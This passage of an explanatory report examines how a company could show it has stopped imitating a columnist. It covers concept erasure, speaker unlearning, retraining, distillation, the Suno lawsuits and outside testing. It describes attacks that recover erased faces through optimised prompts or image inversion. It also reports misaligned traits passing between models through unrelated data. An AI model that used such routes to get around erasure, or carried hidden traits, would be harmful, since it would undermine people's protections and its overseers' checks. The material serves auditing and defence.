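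It recognised the erased people in under 1% of TEA's pictures. It recognised the other celebrities 89.8% of the time with the unaltered model, 89.7% when TEA had erased one person and 82.6% when TEA had erased ten. GLoCE, a rival method that adds a small switchable module to the denoiser for each erased person, did less harm to pictures of the other celebrities but left the erased people recognisable in 5.2% of their pictures when it erased five or ten.

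Plain prompts are an easy test of erasure. With ten people erased, Farashah and colleagues ran an attack that uses the model's weights to optimise its prompts, and scored it on 50 pictures. The table shows those results alongside the share of plain-prompt pictures that contained any face. AdvUnlearn and DES, like TEA, alter the text encoder.

| Method | Attack success rate, optimised prompts | Pictures of erased people with a detectable face |
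|---|---|---|
| ESD | 92% | 66–74% |
| UCE | 76% | over 98% |
| GLoCE | 38% | over 98% |
| AdvUnlearn | 6% | 71% with one person erased, 83% with five |
| DES | 6% | 75% with ten people erased |
| TEA | 4% | at least 96.8% |

The last column shows a flaw in the scoring. Under the usual rule, an attack succeeds only if the detector finds a face and identifies it correctly, so a picture with no face counts as a successful erasure. A model that generated an empty studio for every request for Velling would get a perfect score. Farashah and colleagues point out that pictures without faces account for part of ESD's and AdvUnlearn's good results on plain prompts.

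A tester can correct for this by reporting two numbers. If Ostrel's model produces 250 pictures, of which 175 contain a face and 14 show Velling, the usual score is 14 out of 250, or 5.6%, but the score among pictures with faces is 14 out of 175, or 8%. Whether an empty studio is an acceptable result depends on the order. It satisfies an order to stop imitating Velling, but it also means that the model can no longer draw a woman at a microphone when Velling's name is in the prompt, which may be a sign of wider damage.

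The detector can identify only people on its list, which limits its use for anyone outside show business. For Velling, a tester would need a face matcher with her photographs as the reference, and some of her readers to look at the results.

### Starting from an image

All the attacks so far work through the prompt. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether an erased model could still produce a face from an empty prompt. The attack starts with a picture of the person and works backwards through the diffusion process to find noise from which the erased model will regenerate that picture. It then runs the model forwards from that noise and checks the result with the celebrity detector.

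They used the unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.4 to make 50 pictures each of Taylor Swift, Elon Musk and Adam Lambert, and tested models from which ESD or STEREO had erased one of these people. The prompt attacks are grouped below by the access they need, with the best result in each class.

| Erasure and attack | Swift | Musk | Lambert |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, prompts found without the weights | 12% | 6% | 4% |
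| ESD, prompts optimised with the weights | 98% | 100% | 92% |
| ESD, starting from an image | 96% | 98% | 94% |
| STEREO, all five prompt attacks | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| STEREO, starting from an image | 94% | 46% | 64% |

ESD fails against anyone who has the weights, whichever way they attack. STEREO's results are more troubling for verification, because an auditor who tried only prompts would have found a perfect erasure even though the denoiser could still produce Swift's face in 47 of 50 attempts. Xiang and colleagues conclude that erasure methods tend to cut the link between the name and the face but leave the visual knowledge in place.

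They took some trouble over an obvious objection, which is that the starting noise might simply smuggle the picture through. An earlier version of their method "recovered" Swift from an untrained network in 88% of attempts, although such a network has learned nothing about anybody. So they added a check on the total size of the numbers at each step. If z₀ is the compressed picture and D is how many numbers it contains, adding noise in the normal way gives an expected sum of squares of

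a_t ‖z₀‖² + (1 − a_t) D

where a_t falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise takes over. The sum should therefore move steadily towards D. On the untrained network it collapsed, which showed that the path was not a real diffusion process. When Xiang and colleagues penalised paths of that kind, the false recoveries of Swift fell to zero, while the recoveries from erased models stayed high.

The control rules out a network that can't draw anything. A more informative control would be a model trained without any pictures of Swift. People already use the same backwards procedure to edit photographs of their friends, who are presumably not in the model's training data, so the procedure might regenerate Swift's face from such a model too, much as the retrained VoiceBox copied voices that were missing from its training data. In that case, a score of 94% would show that the model being tested can draw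 faces, but would be very weak evidence that it had kept hers. Retraining an image generator for one test is expensive, but an auditor could cheaply run the procedure on photographs of unknown people. Only a higher recovery rate for the erased person than for these people would be evidence that something specific to that person remained.

The attack also requires the model's weights, and it returns roughly the picture the attacker started with, such as Velling at her desk. That is much less useful than being able to put her in a new scene. STEREO could therefore be adequate for a product that Ostrel runs on its own servers and that accepts only text, but it would be a poor basis for claiming that nothing of her face remains in the model.

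### VisualErase

Two months later, largely the same researchers proposed a remedy. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VISUALERASE*, trained the denoiser on pictures of the person as well as on the name. They took 50 pictures of Taylor Swift and had another model replace her face with that of an invented woman, keeping the pose, the lighting and everything outside the face. Training adds noise to the original picture and teaches the denoiser to predict whatever noise would lead to the edited one:

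ε_redirect = (z_t − α_t z_edited) / σ_t

The numbers α_t and σ_t set how much picture and how much noise there is at step t. For example, if a value is 2 in Swift's picture and 1 in the edited version, and α = 0.8, σ = 0.6 and the added noise is 0.5, then the noisy value is 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9. An ordinary denoiser predicts the true noise, 0.5, which recovers the original 2. The redirected target is (1.9 − 0.8 × 1) / 0.6, or about 1.83, and removing that much noise gives 1, the value in the invented woman's face.

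The training applies this target with both the original prompt and an empty one. In a test on Van Gogh's style, training with the original prompt alone let the image-based attack succeed in 66% of cases. Training with the empty prompt alone cut that to 2%, and using both cut it to zero. Another term keeps the model's predictions for the edited pictures unchanged, which protects its general quality.

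These are the results for Taylor Swift:

| Test | Unaltered model | ESD | STEREO | VisualErase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 100% | 38% | 0% | 0% |
| Most successful prompt search | 100% | 98% | 0% | 8% |
| Artificial word learned from pictures | 84% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Starting from an image | 100% | 96% | 94% | 6% |

VisualErase is the only method here that resists every class of attack, and it did less damage to ordinary pictures than STEREO. Even the 8% may be too high, because Xiang and colleagues printed all eight pictures that the detector counted as successes for three prompt attacks and judged that none looks like Swift.

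The evidence is still narrow, covering one celebrity and one model from 2022. The researchers used the same detector to locate the faces to replace, check that the replacements no longer looked like Swift, and score the final results, so the training may have favoured changes that affect this detector's scores over changes that people notice. An independent face matcher and a panel of fans would be a fairer test. The choice of scorer can decide the outcome. In the paper's experiments on nudity, one attack's success rate against VisualErase was 30.5% under a standard detector and zero under a stricter procedure that the researchers had calibrated themselves. That procedure raised no false alarms on its calibration pictures, but it missed 4 of the 19 that showed nudity.

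No one tested whether brief further training would bring Swift back, either. Farashah and colleagues likewise put relearning outside the scope of their work on TEA. Relearning matters for faces because image generators learn new ones easily. In 2022, a method called DreamBooth taught a model a new subject from three to five photographs. An erased model will therefore nearly always relearn Velling's face, so the useful measure is how much less training it needs than a model that never learned the face.

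### Harm to other faces, and video

The denoiser uses the same weights for everyone's face, so erasing one person can damage the model's images of others. Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They prompted for pictures of two celebrities, one erased (Anna Kendrick, Elon Musk or Bill Clinton) and one not. After one variant of ESD, the detector recognised the celebrity who had not been erased in only 15% to 39% of pictures. After UCE, it did so in 57% to 59%. The two best methods, GLoCE and the paper's own NLCE, kept that celebrity recognisable in 93% to 97% of pictures and almost never showed the erased person.

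Both of the best methods change only the part of the picture where the erased person would appear. NLCE does this while the model is running, and turns on when the prompt contains the person's name or something close to it. It is a precise form of suppression, but people who run the model themselves can leave it out.

Companions in a photograph are a fairly mild test, since Musk's companion needn't look like him. Shi and colleagues found more worrying results with dogs. After the same variant of ESD erased the Chesapeake Bay retriever, a classifier identified other breeds correctly in only 42% of pictures. When another method, MACE, erased ten breeds at once, accuracy on the remaining breeds was below 2%. If erasure affects faces in the same way, the people most at risk from an erasure of Velling are women of about her age and colouring. None of the celebrity tests measured harm to lookalikes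 specifically, although a tester could do so by choosing the "keep" group with a face matcher instead of using the benchmark's celebrities.

Erasing a face from a video generator is harder in practice, because a face that appears for only half a second can still be captured in a screenshot. In *EraseSAE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to erase five public figures from two video generators, CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo. They trained an extra network to break the generator's internal activity into many separate features, then picked out those that respond to one person and hardly at all to the others. During generation, these features show where in each frame the person is forming, and the program steers only that region towards something else.

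On average, a celebrity detector then recognised the erased person 8.0% of the time on CogVideoX and 19.2% on HunyuanVideo. It recognised the other four celebrities only 58.6% and 61.5% of the time, but even the unaltered video models often fail to draw a celebrity recognisably. The 19.2% rate on HunyuanVideo would be hard to defend under an order like Velling's. The erasure also depends on a program that runs alongside the generator and leaves the generator's weights unchanged, although Wang and colleagues describe the erasure as permanent.

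Erasing "Nora Velling" from the video model might not change Ostrel's talking face. Software that animates a presenter usually starts from a portrait, and if Ostrel's does, the face comes from that stored picture rather than from anything the model associates with her name. Ostrel would then have to delete the portrait and stop customers from uploading another.

### Copying a voice from a few seconds of speech

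The same problem is much worse for voices. A model can imitate a speaker from about three seconds of audio. Researchers call this *zero-shot* speech synthesis because the model needs no training examples of the speaker.

VoiceBox, the system Kim and colleagues set out to change, learned to imitate voices by reconstructing hidden parts of recordings from the transcript and the sound on either side. The surrounding sound reveals how the person speaks, so the model learns to continue in the same voice. To clone Velling, a user supplies a few seconds of her programme and the words to say, and the model generates the new speech as if it were a missing part of her recording.

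This is why leaving her out of the training data achieves so little, and why Kim and colleagues didn't try to reproduce the effect of retraining. Their model has to do something that no ordinary model does, which is to copy every voice it hears except those on a list. They call their main method *teacher-guided unlearning*, and it works like this:

1. The original model, which acts as the teacher, receives a text but no voice sample. It reads the text in a voice that depends on the random noise it starts from, so each attempt produces a different speaker.
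2. The model under training receives the same text together with a sample of a person on the list.
3. Training pushes its output towards the teacher's recording, as though it had heard no sample.
4. For everybody else, training continues in the normal way, and the model goes on learning to copy the sample.

A single objective, 0.2 × L_remain + 0.8 × L_forget, combines the two goals and gives forgetting four times the weight. Training needs the teacher because it requires two voices reading the same words with the same timing, and nobody has recordings of strangers reading Velling's scripts. Kim and colleagues also tried joining a listed speaker's recording to someone else's and having the model fill in the second part. The model then had real speech on only one side of the gap, which made the task harder and the results worse.

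Retraining barely changed how closely the model copied the ten listed speakers. Teacher-guided unlearning cut their similarity score from 0.708 to about 0.17, the level for two different people's voices. For speakers who weren't on the list, similarity fell from 0.649 to about 0.63.

Each new person who wins an order requires another round of training. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026) presents an alternative called TruS, which leaves the weights alone and changes the model's hidden states while it is generating speech. In its simplest form, this kind of steering takes a direction v, scaled to length 1, that separates one speaker from others, and subtracts the part of the hidden state h that lies along it:

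h′ = h − α(h·v)v

If h·v is 4 and α is 1, the new state has no component left in that direction. TruS aims to change the speaker's identity while preserving the rhythm and emotion of the speech. It needs only a sample of the voice to work out what to suppress, so it also covers people who were never in the training data, and its tests include speakers from both inside and outside that data. This is a considerable advantage for Ostrel, because the next claimant may be someone whose voice was never in its models' training data. The drawback, as usual with run-time methods, is that anybody who has the weights can run the model without the steering.

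### A replacement voice, and a record of the original

A model that is not allowed to answer in Velling's voice must still answer in some voice. Kim and colleagues have the teacher supply a different voice each time, because any consistent change to hers would be reversible to some degree. The simplest approach would be to disguise her voice, for example by lowering the pitch by a fixed amount, but a user who worked out the amount could raise it again.

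Customers would soon learn that a single substitute voice meant "Nora Velling", and could keep using it as her character. The voice might also resemble a real person's, and that person would then have grounds to complain.

Kim and colleagues measure this variety with a score called spk-ZRF. For each text, it compares the speaker embedding of the unlearned model's output with that of the original model reading the text without a sample. It converts both embeddings into probability distributions and calculates how far apart they are:

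spk-ZRF = 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero for identical distributions, so a score near 1 is supposed to mean that the voices are as random as those the original model invents. On the listed speakers, teacher-guided unlearning raised the score by 2.95% over the original model. That is a very small difference between a model that clones people closely and one that doesn't, so the measure is probably too insensitive to settle a dispute. A tester could instead generate 50 clips from samples of Velling's voice and check that none resembles her, then that they don't resemble one another.

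Both methods also need to recognise Velling to avoid her. When a customer uploads a clip, the system must treat her voice differently from every other voice. TruS needs something derived from her voice to steer away from, and a way to tell when to use it. Teacher-guided unlearning trains on her recordings and leaves the ability to recognise her in the weights. VisualErase does something similar with pictures, since the denoiser has to turn Swift's face into a stranger's without doing the same to every face. A model treated this way can hold more information about the target than one that never encountered her. If Velling wasn't in the original training data, Ostrel has to collect recordings of her voice before it can use either voice method.

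This recognition can help identify an anonymous speaker. Suppose somebody uploads an anonymous recording, perhaps of a source talking to a journalist, to Ostrel's speech model. The model copies nearly every voice it is given, so if it repeatedly produces unrelated voices for this clip, the speaker is probably on the list or sounds like someone who is. A short list would greatly narrow the possibilities.

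The record is easier to control when it sits in a separate file, as it can with run-time steering or a filter that matches outputs. Ostrel can encrypt that file, show it to an auditor, and delete it if Velling changes her mind. Once training has spread the information through the weights, every copy of the model contains it, and removing it would be another unlearning problem.

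## Retraining without the person's data

Retraining avoids that problem. Ostrel would remove Velling's material from its training data and train a new model from random weights. Because that model would never have processed anything of hers, there would be nothing for brief further training or compression to restore. The new model also meets the formal standard by definition, because that standard compares every other method with a model trained without her data. Researchers therefore use retraining as the standard of comparison for unlearning.

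Some of the best evidence for retraining without a person's data comes from work on dangerous knowledge. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion weights. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of that text, more than ten times better than existing methods of protecting a finished model. A retrained model would probably learn to imitate Velling's prose faster than it would learn virology, since a model that writes good English already has most of what it needs. But it would learn no faster than a model that had never seen her work, which is the most an order can reasonably require.

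Retraining without Velling's data can settle the matter, as Ostrel's lawyers would like, only if Ostrel found all of her data, none of it has returned by another route, and a model trained without it cannot imitate her.

### Finding everything that came from her

Velling's newspaper can supply a list of her 900 columns, and Ostrel can delete every exact match. Altered copies are harder to find, because websites change headlines, cut paragraphs or translate articles when they repost them. Web text is often repeated, and in 2021 Katherine Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in a widely used training dataset.

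Engineers usually look for near-copies by breaking each document into short runs of words and comparing the two sets of runs, A and B:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This works well for reposts but badly for quotations. Suppose a 600-word blog post quotes 60 words from an 800-word column. The column contains 796 five-word runs, the post contains 596, and they share 56. The score is the shared runs divided by all the different runs in the two texts, 56 / 1,336, or about 4%, which is far below any sensible cut-off for a copy. A search for long identical passages would find the quotation, but Ostrel would have to run it separately, and it would still miss a paraphrase.

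Recordings are often unlabelled. Velling may be a guest on somebody's podcast, or her programme may be playing in the background of a home video. Ostrel can search for her with speaker verification. If its speech data consists of 6 million ten-second clips and she speaks in 3,000 of them, a matcher that catches 90% of her clips, with a false match rate of 0.01%, leaves 300 behind, or 50 minutes of her voice. A looser cut-off might catch 99% and leave only five minutes, but with a false match rate of 1% it would also remove about 60,000 clips of other people. Ostrel can accept this because a false match here only discards a clip that isn't needed for training, whereas in an output filter it would block a customer's work.

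The order has to specify whether "Ms Velling's data" includes other people's descriptions and imitations of her writing, since the phrase could be read either way and a search can't settle the question. A profile that calls her prose clipped and teasing contains none of her writing, and neither does a reader's parody, but a model can learn something about how she writes from both. If Ostrel removes them, the new model won't be able to identify her and may invent an answer when a student asks who she is. If Ostrel keeps them, the model will still associate her name with information about her.

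An outsider can't run any of these searches without the training data. When the big record labels sued Suno in 2024, they listed only 560 recordings as examples, because the company would not tell them what it had trained on. After gaining access to the data through the court process, they identified 60,202 more, according to PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026). Sony also sought to add 30,442 works to its case against the rival service Udio, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit* (2026). Labels have catalogues to search with, but hardly any private person has a list of every recording they appear in.

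Missing a small amount of the person's data may not matter much in practice. In 2024 Sahil Verma and colleagues estimated that an image generator needs 200 to 600 pictures of a person or an artist's work in its training data, depending on the model and the subject, before it can imitate them recognisably. A dozen overlooked photographs of Velling would be far below that range. The estimate covers only pictures, though, and Ostrel can't rely on it to claim that it has met the formal standard, which requires removing everything in the forget set.

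### The cost, and training in pieces

As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Ostrel's model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so retraining it would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need 4.4 million hours. At $2 an hour, this would cost nearly $9 million, excluding fine-tuning and testing. Velling's columns amount to about a million tokens, or one in 15 million. Ostrel would have to spend the same amount again if another person won an order.

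*Sharded training* reduces the bill by making it possible to retrain only part of a system. Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues proposed the best-known version, SISA, in 2019. It works like this:

1. Divide the training data into separate shards, and train a separate model on each.
2. Feed each shard to its model in slices, and save a copy of the model after every slice.
3. Combine the models' answers, for instance by majority vote.
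4. When somebody's data has to go, return to the copy saved just before the slice that contained it, and retrain that one model from there.

The rest of the system was never trained on the person's data, so this method removes the data as completely as full retraining. Bourtoule and colleagues made removal 4.63 times faster than retraining from scratch on a set of shopping records and 2.45 times faster on photographs of house numbers, but only 1.36 times faster on ImageNet, a much harder object-recognition task.

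SISA suits systems that choose from a list of labels. Large generative models get much of their ability from training a single model on all the data, and twenty models each trained on a twentieth of the text would all write worse. Ostrel would also have to run all twenty for every token. Text models could average their probabilities for the next word, but image models would produce twenty different portraits, and there is no obvious way to take a majority vote among them.

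Scattered data causes more trouble. Ostrel could put all of Velling's columns in one shard, but it can't easily do that with copies and quotations it doesn't know about. If 30 stray copies fall at random among 20 shards, they will on average affect

20 × (1 − 0.95³⁰) ≈ 16

of them, and Ostrel is back to retraining most of the system.

FlexOlmo, a 2025 design from the Allen Institute for AI, adapts the idea to language models. Each owner of a body of text trains a separate "expert" on it alongside a shared public model, and the operator can later leave any expert out. A newspaper could withdraw its whole archive this way in moments. Velling could not withdraw just her own columns unless they had their own expert. Even then, the public model would retain whatever it had learned from quotations of her.

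Ostrel's cheapest option is often to wait for its next model. Companies replace their models regularly, so a court could require Ostrel to leave Velling's data out of the next one's training and run a filter until then. Suno's newest model came about in roughly this way.

### The dispute over Suno v6

Universal, Sony and Warner sued Suno in June 2024 over the recordings it had used for training. Warner settled in November 2025. According to *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026), Suno agreed in that settlement to retire its existing models. It launched their replacement, v6, on 9 September 2026.

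Suno trained its v6 model "entirely from scratch," its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said in Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models* (2026). He said the training data differed from that of earlier models and included nothing from Universal or Sony. It combined licensed recordings with "user data", and the team also applied what it had learned about what users want. Suno explained that the user data consists of preferences, not uploaded audio. The service makes two versions of each song, and Suno records signals about which one the user prefers.

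Universal and Sony didn't accept this and filed a second suit on 18 September over the 60,202 recordings, with potential damages of about $9 billion. According to Schwarzkopp (2026), in *Universal Music und Sony Music klagen auch gegen neues Suno-Modell*, they allege that Suno built v6 by *knowledge distillation*, training a new model to reproduce what an older one learned to do. They say the value of their recordings passed into the old models, then into those models' songs, and then into v6, which they call "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". Schwarzkopp traces the claim to a podcast in which Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said that v6 builds on the outputs, experience and user data of its predecessors.

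Suno called the allegations fundamentally wrong in fact and in law. It said it trained v6 on licensed content, on interactions that include its community's contributions and preference signals, and on its team's accumulated knowledge. According to Begeek's *Suno pensait avoir blindé son IA musicale, Sony et UMG ripostent* (2026), the labels take "interactions" to include songs that the older models generated. *Suno wehrt sich medial gegen neue Klage der Majors* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) treats Suno's statement as confirmation that it trained v6 on old outputs, but the words it quotes are vaguer, because a "contribution" could be a song or a rating.

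In its formal answer on 20 October, Suno admitted that it built its models by showing a program millions of recordings and that it took audio from YouTube for training. It denied that this was unlawful, pleaded fair use and denied the labels' remaining allegations, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). The court has not ruled on any of these issues.

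Both sides' descriptions of v6 could be accurate. "From scratch" means that training started from random weights, but a model trained that way can still learn from another model's songs. The fact that the user data consists of preferences doesn't rule this out, because each preference is a judgement about two songs, both presumably generated by an older model. Some common training methods use the pair directly, making the preferred song more probable and the rejected one less so. If Suno used such a method, it trained v6 on old outputs. If it only drew general lessons from the preferences, for example that listeners dislike long introductions, hardly anything of an individual singer could have carried over to v6.

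A new model can learn a person's voice from clips generated by an old model that could copy it. Suppose Ostrel trains its new speech model on 5 million clips from the old one, and one clip in 1,000 sounds like Velling. The new model has 5,000 clips to learn her voice from. None of them is a recording of her, so a search for her programme would miss them. Ostrel would have to run its voice matcher over the generated clips as well.

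### Names in v6

Jason Isbell and his fellow plaintiffs also addressed v6 in their amended complaint, filed on 24 November. They argue that a label's licence for a recording gives Suno no right to the artist's identity, and they allege that v6 still accepts their names. According to Houghton, entering Franz Nicolay's name produced accordion-led folk-punk, and entering salsa bandleader Willie Colón's name produced salsa with trombones. Colón's name also appeared in the lyrics, with its accent. Suno maintains that its current models turn such names into general descriptions.

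The judge's 25 November denial of Suno's motion to dismiss was procedural, and Suno can presumably make the same arguments against the new complaint (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026, *Your voice is not a genre*).

The two examples have the same weakness as those from the older models. The instruments fit a general description of each musician, so an accordion doesn't show that v6 has learned how Nicolay sings. The part of the system that received Colón's name may also only write lyrics.

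A more telling test would use a singer whose recordings Suno says it left out. Elvis Presley's estate sued Suno in November, alleging that the service imitates his voice despite its filter on names (Loupia, 2026, *Suno fait l'objet de deux nouvelles plaintes pour des imitations présumées*). Presley recorded for RCA, which Sony owns. If v6 can sing like him without a sample, it didn't learn to do so from recordings that Sony licensed. It might have learned from older models' songs, but it might also have learned from Presley's many imitators, some of whom are probably in the licensed catalogues. A tester would therefore want several Sony and Universal artists with distinctive voices and few imitators.

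### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An old model could also pass on traits to a new model trained on its outputs, even if those outputs have nothing to do with the person. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that this can happen between language models, and called it *subliminal learning*.

Researchers instructed a model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A program discarded anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned a second copy of the same original model, the "student", on the lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to give harmful answers, and the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations,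 such as 666, from its lists. Its student gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for the control models.

The effect depends on the student and teacher starting from the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a simple version of this. Let J describe how much the model's output changes when each of its starting weights changes a little, and let Δ be the small change that gave the teacher its trait. The teacher's output on any input then differs from the starting model's by about JΔ. One training step that moves the student towards that output changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJΔ. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

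Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about. Suppose a model has two weights, J is (2, 1) and the teacher's change was (0.1, 0). The output shifts by 0.2, and the student's step is proportional to 0.2 × (2, 1) = (0.4, 0.2), so its first weight moves in the same direction as the teacher's. If the student started from different weights, it would have a different J and could move away from the teacher.

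The experiments agreed with the proof. Training on number lists from a small GPT model changed another copy of that model but not a model from a different family. Later in 2025, Simon Schrodi and colleagues found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed the effect, even between matching models.

Ostrel can therefore have its old model write arithmetic exercises for the new one with little risk of passing on Velling's manner, as long as the new model starts from fresh random weights. Engineers sometimes reuse the random seed that determines a model's starting weights, so that two training runs are easier to compare. Ostrel should use a different seed, which takes no extra work. The same reasoning suggests that if Suno did start v6 from scratch, the older models could pass on only what a listener could hear in their songs. Nobody has published a test of this on music.

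### Distilling an unlearned model

Distillation can also help Velling. If a new model learns only what appears in an older model's outputs, an older model that has stopped imitating her should pass on few imitations.

Bruce W. Lee and colleagues tested this in 2025 on small models. In one experiment, they tried to remove Korean from a model that had learned English and Korean. They first used an ideal kind of unlearning, training the model to give the same outputs as one that had never seen Korean. It did so almost perfectly, but a little further training quickly restored its Korean. They then trained a model with random weights to copy the same outputs. It behaved the same way, but it relearned Korean about as slowly as a model that had never known any. The two models gave matching answers and differed only in what their weights still held, so ordinary questioning would not have told them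 apart.

Training a new model on another's outputs is still expensive. Lee and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise, UNDO, which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it. Each weight θ becomes

(1 − α)θ + αβn

where n is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old weight the noise replaces. The damaged model then trains on the outputs of the undamaged one until it works properly again. A higher α destroys more of what the weights hold but makes the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost. The engineers also had to label only 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted.

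That last figure may matter more to Ostrel than the saving in computing. Ostrel would need good examples of Velling's work, but it wouldn't have to find every quotation and background recording. However, Korean is much easier to separate from English than one columnist's prose is from another's. The new model would also learn from any imitations that the unlearned model still produced. If 3% of the unlearned model's answers to requests for a Velling column are recognisably hers, Ostrel should leave such requests out of the training data or check the answers first.

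The result doesn't meet the formal standard, because the old model's other outputs may contain traces of her. It could still count as "stopped" if that means the weights give nobody a real head start in imitating her, which is probably all Velling needs from the weights.

### Imitating someone the model never learned

Even if Ostrel finds all of Velling's data, excludes it, and trains a new model for each of its products, a customer can still upload twenty seconds of her programme and have the speech model read a text in her voice. The retrained VoiceBox similarly copied speakers it had not been trained on.

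An image generator retrained without a person's pictures may still be able to draw their face. In 2022, Rinon Gal and colleagues showed that three to five pictures of a new subject are enough to find an artificial "word" that makes a generator draw it. The method, *textual inversion*, leaves the generator's weights unchanged. A generator that can draw a wide variety of faces can therefore draw many it has never seen, given the right input.

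Retraining accomplishes more with prose. If a customer pasted in three of Velling's columns, most current language models would probably imitate her poorly or repeat her sentences. That protection may not last, because leaving a columnist out of the training data will matter less as models get better at following examples. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models had very little knowledge of biological threats in their weights, but they could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt.

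A customer can also describe Velling without supplying any of her work. The customer might ask for a late-night presenter in her fifties who writes short, teasing sentences and ends on a question. A retrained model can follow the whole description because it learned about short sentences and late-night radio from other people. The first attempt will probably resemble a type of columnist more than Velling herself. But a customer who knows her work can keep pointing out what is wrong, which supplies the knowledge of her that Ostrel removed, and after ten rounds the column may fool some of her readers. Descriptions work less well for a voice, since few people can describe what makes one recognisable.

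Whether Ostrel has breached the order in such a case is partly a legal question. If a user describes Velling in detail and publishes the result as hers, the user is more obviously at fault than Ostrel. Ostrel's position is worse if its product encourages such requests, or if the prompt "a witty late-night presenter" is enough to produce an imitation of her.

### What an order can ask of retraining

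Retraining protects Velling without relying on Ostrel's continued good behaviour. If someone steals the new weights or Ostrel sells them, the recipient gets a model no better at imitating her than one from a company that never had her data. Filters don't offer this protection, and unlearning does so only if its effects survive relearning.

Retraining protects Velling only from the new model. Ostrel also has to withdraw the old one, its compressed versions and any adapters, as Suno agreed to do in its settlement with Warner. An order should require Ostrel to stop using the old weights by a fixed date. It should also cover both Velling's own material and material the old model generated, and specify whether other people's descriptions of her must be removed.

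For Velling's voice, the order needs a separate term about uploaded samples. Ostrel could refuse uploads that match her voice, or accept only voices whose owners have recorded their consent. If Velling could have only one remedy for the speech product, this term would serve her better than a retrained model.

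## What an outside tester can show

Suppose Ostrel alters its language and speech models, adds a filter, and tells the court again that it no longer imitates Velling. The court appoints a tester with black-box access, who can send requests to Ostrel's products and examine the outputs, as any customer can. Such a test is fairly cheap and doesn't require Ostrel to hand over its models. It also measures the outputs themselves, which are what Velling complained about.

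### Fixing the terms in advance

Of the five readings of "stopped", an outside tester can check only the first three, which concern the product's behaviour. Suppose the court adopts the third and requires that, for every class of request, fewer than 1% of attempts produce a recognisable imitation.

Before sending any requests, the tester writes down which products to test, how many requests to send, which voice matcher and cut-off to use, and what to ask the panel of listeners. The tester files this plan with the court under seal so that Ostrel can't prepare for particular requests. Ostrel names the one version of each model that it wants tested.

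### Choosing the requests

The tester asks for short spoken columns, because they combine Velling's prose and her voice, and uses six classes of request:

- *Direct* requests ask for Velling by name.
- *Descriptions* give her manner and career without the name.
- *Translated* requests ask in another language for a column in English.
- *Role-play* requests make her a character in a story or game.
- *Long conversations* approach the imitation gradually, over many turns.
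- *Sample-supplied* requests include a recording of her programme.

Direct requests are the easiest to block. In July, Moon (2026) reported in *ChatGPT is now refusing requests to write in famous authors' styles* that ChatGPT was declining to imitate both living and dead writers. A tester who sent only direct requests might have given it a perfect score, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model can still write in those styles.

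A product that passes in one medium can also fail in another. Meta's assistant Muse, which played a "fictional" Vanniall, also generated images resembling real women, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* (2026). Ostrel's talking face therefore needs its own test, following the same plan.

The tester sends 300 requests in each class and varies the subject and wording every time. Repeating ten requests 30 times each would also produce 300 clips, but if the filter caught those ten wordings, the other 290 clips would add almost no information.

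### Comparing with the old model and with other people

The tester sends the same requests to Ostrel's old model, which still imitates Velling. If listeners can't recognise her in the old model's output, their failure to recognise her in the altered model's output is very weak evidence that the imitation has stopped. An order that makes Ostrel withdraw the old model should therefore let the court keep a copy for testing.

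The other comparison is with *control persons*, people who resemble Velling but whom the order doesn't protect. The tester runs the voice matcher over several hundred broadcasters, picks the five who sound most like her, and asks for their consent, since the tester will try to get the model to imitate them. The tester then pairs each request for Velling with an otherwise identical request for one of the five.

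Controls are necessary because a tester who tries often enough will get some hits by luck. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) asked models about a news story in which a Polish bus route's number changed from 666 to 669. A model retrained without the story gave a string of meaningless codes as its most probable answer, but when they drew 64 random answers, at least one contained 669. That hit may have been luck, since 669 isn't hard to guess if you know the old number.

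Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, measured how much controls help in a different kind of check, which looks for changes inside image classifiers. Their check was 99.1% accurate when a model had to unlearn a whole category. Accuracy fell to 84.2% without matched pictures that the model was meant to keep, because general changes in the model were then misclassified as unlearning.

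The tester now has 5,400 clips. Sixty regular listeners judge 90 each in a blind recognition test. If a listener names Velling, or the voice matcher does, two more listeners hear the clip, and it counts as an imitation if both name her. These invented results show how many clips out of 300 counted:

| Class of request | Old model, asked for Velling | Altered model, asked for Velling | Altered model, asked for a control person |
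|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 243 | 0 | 2 |
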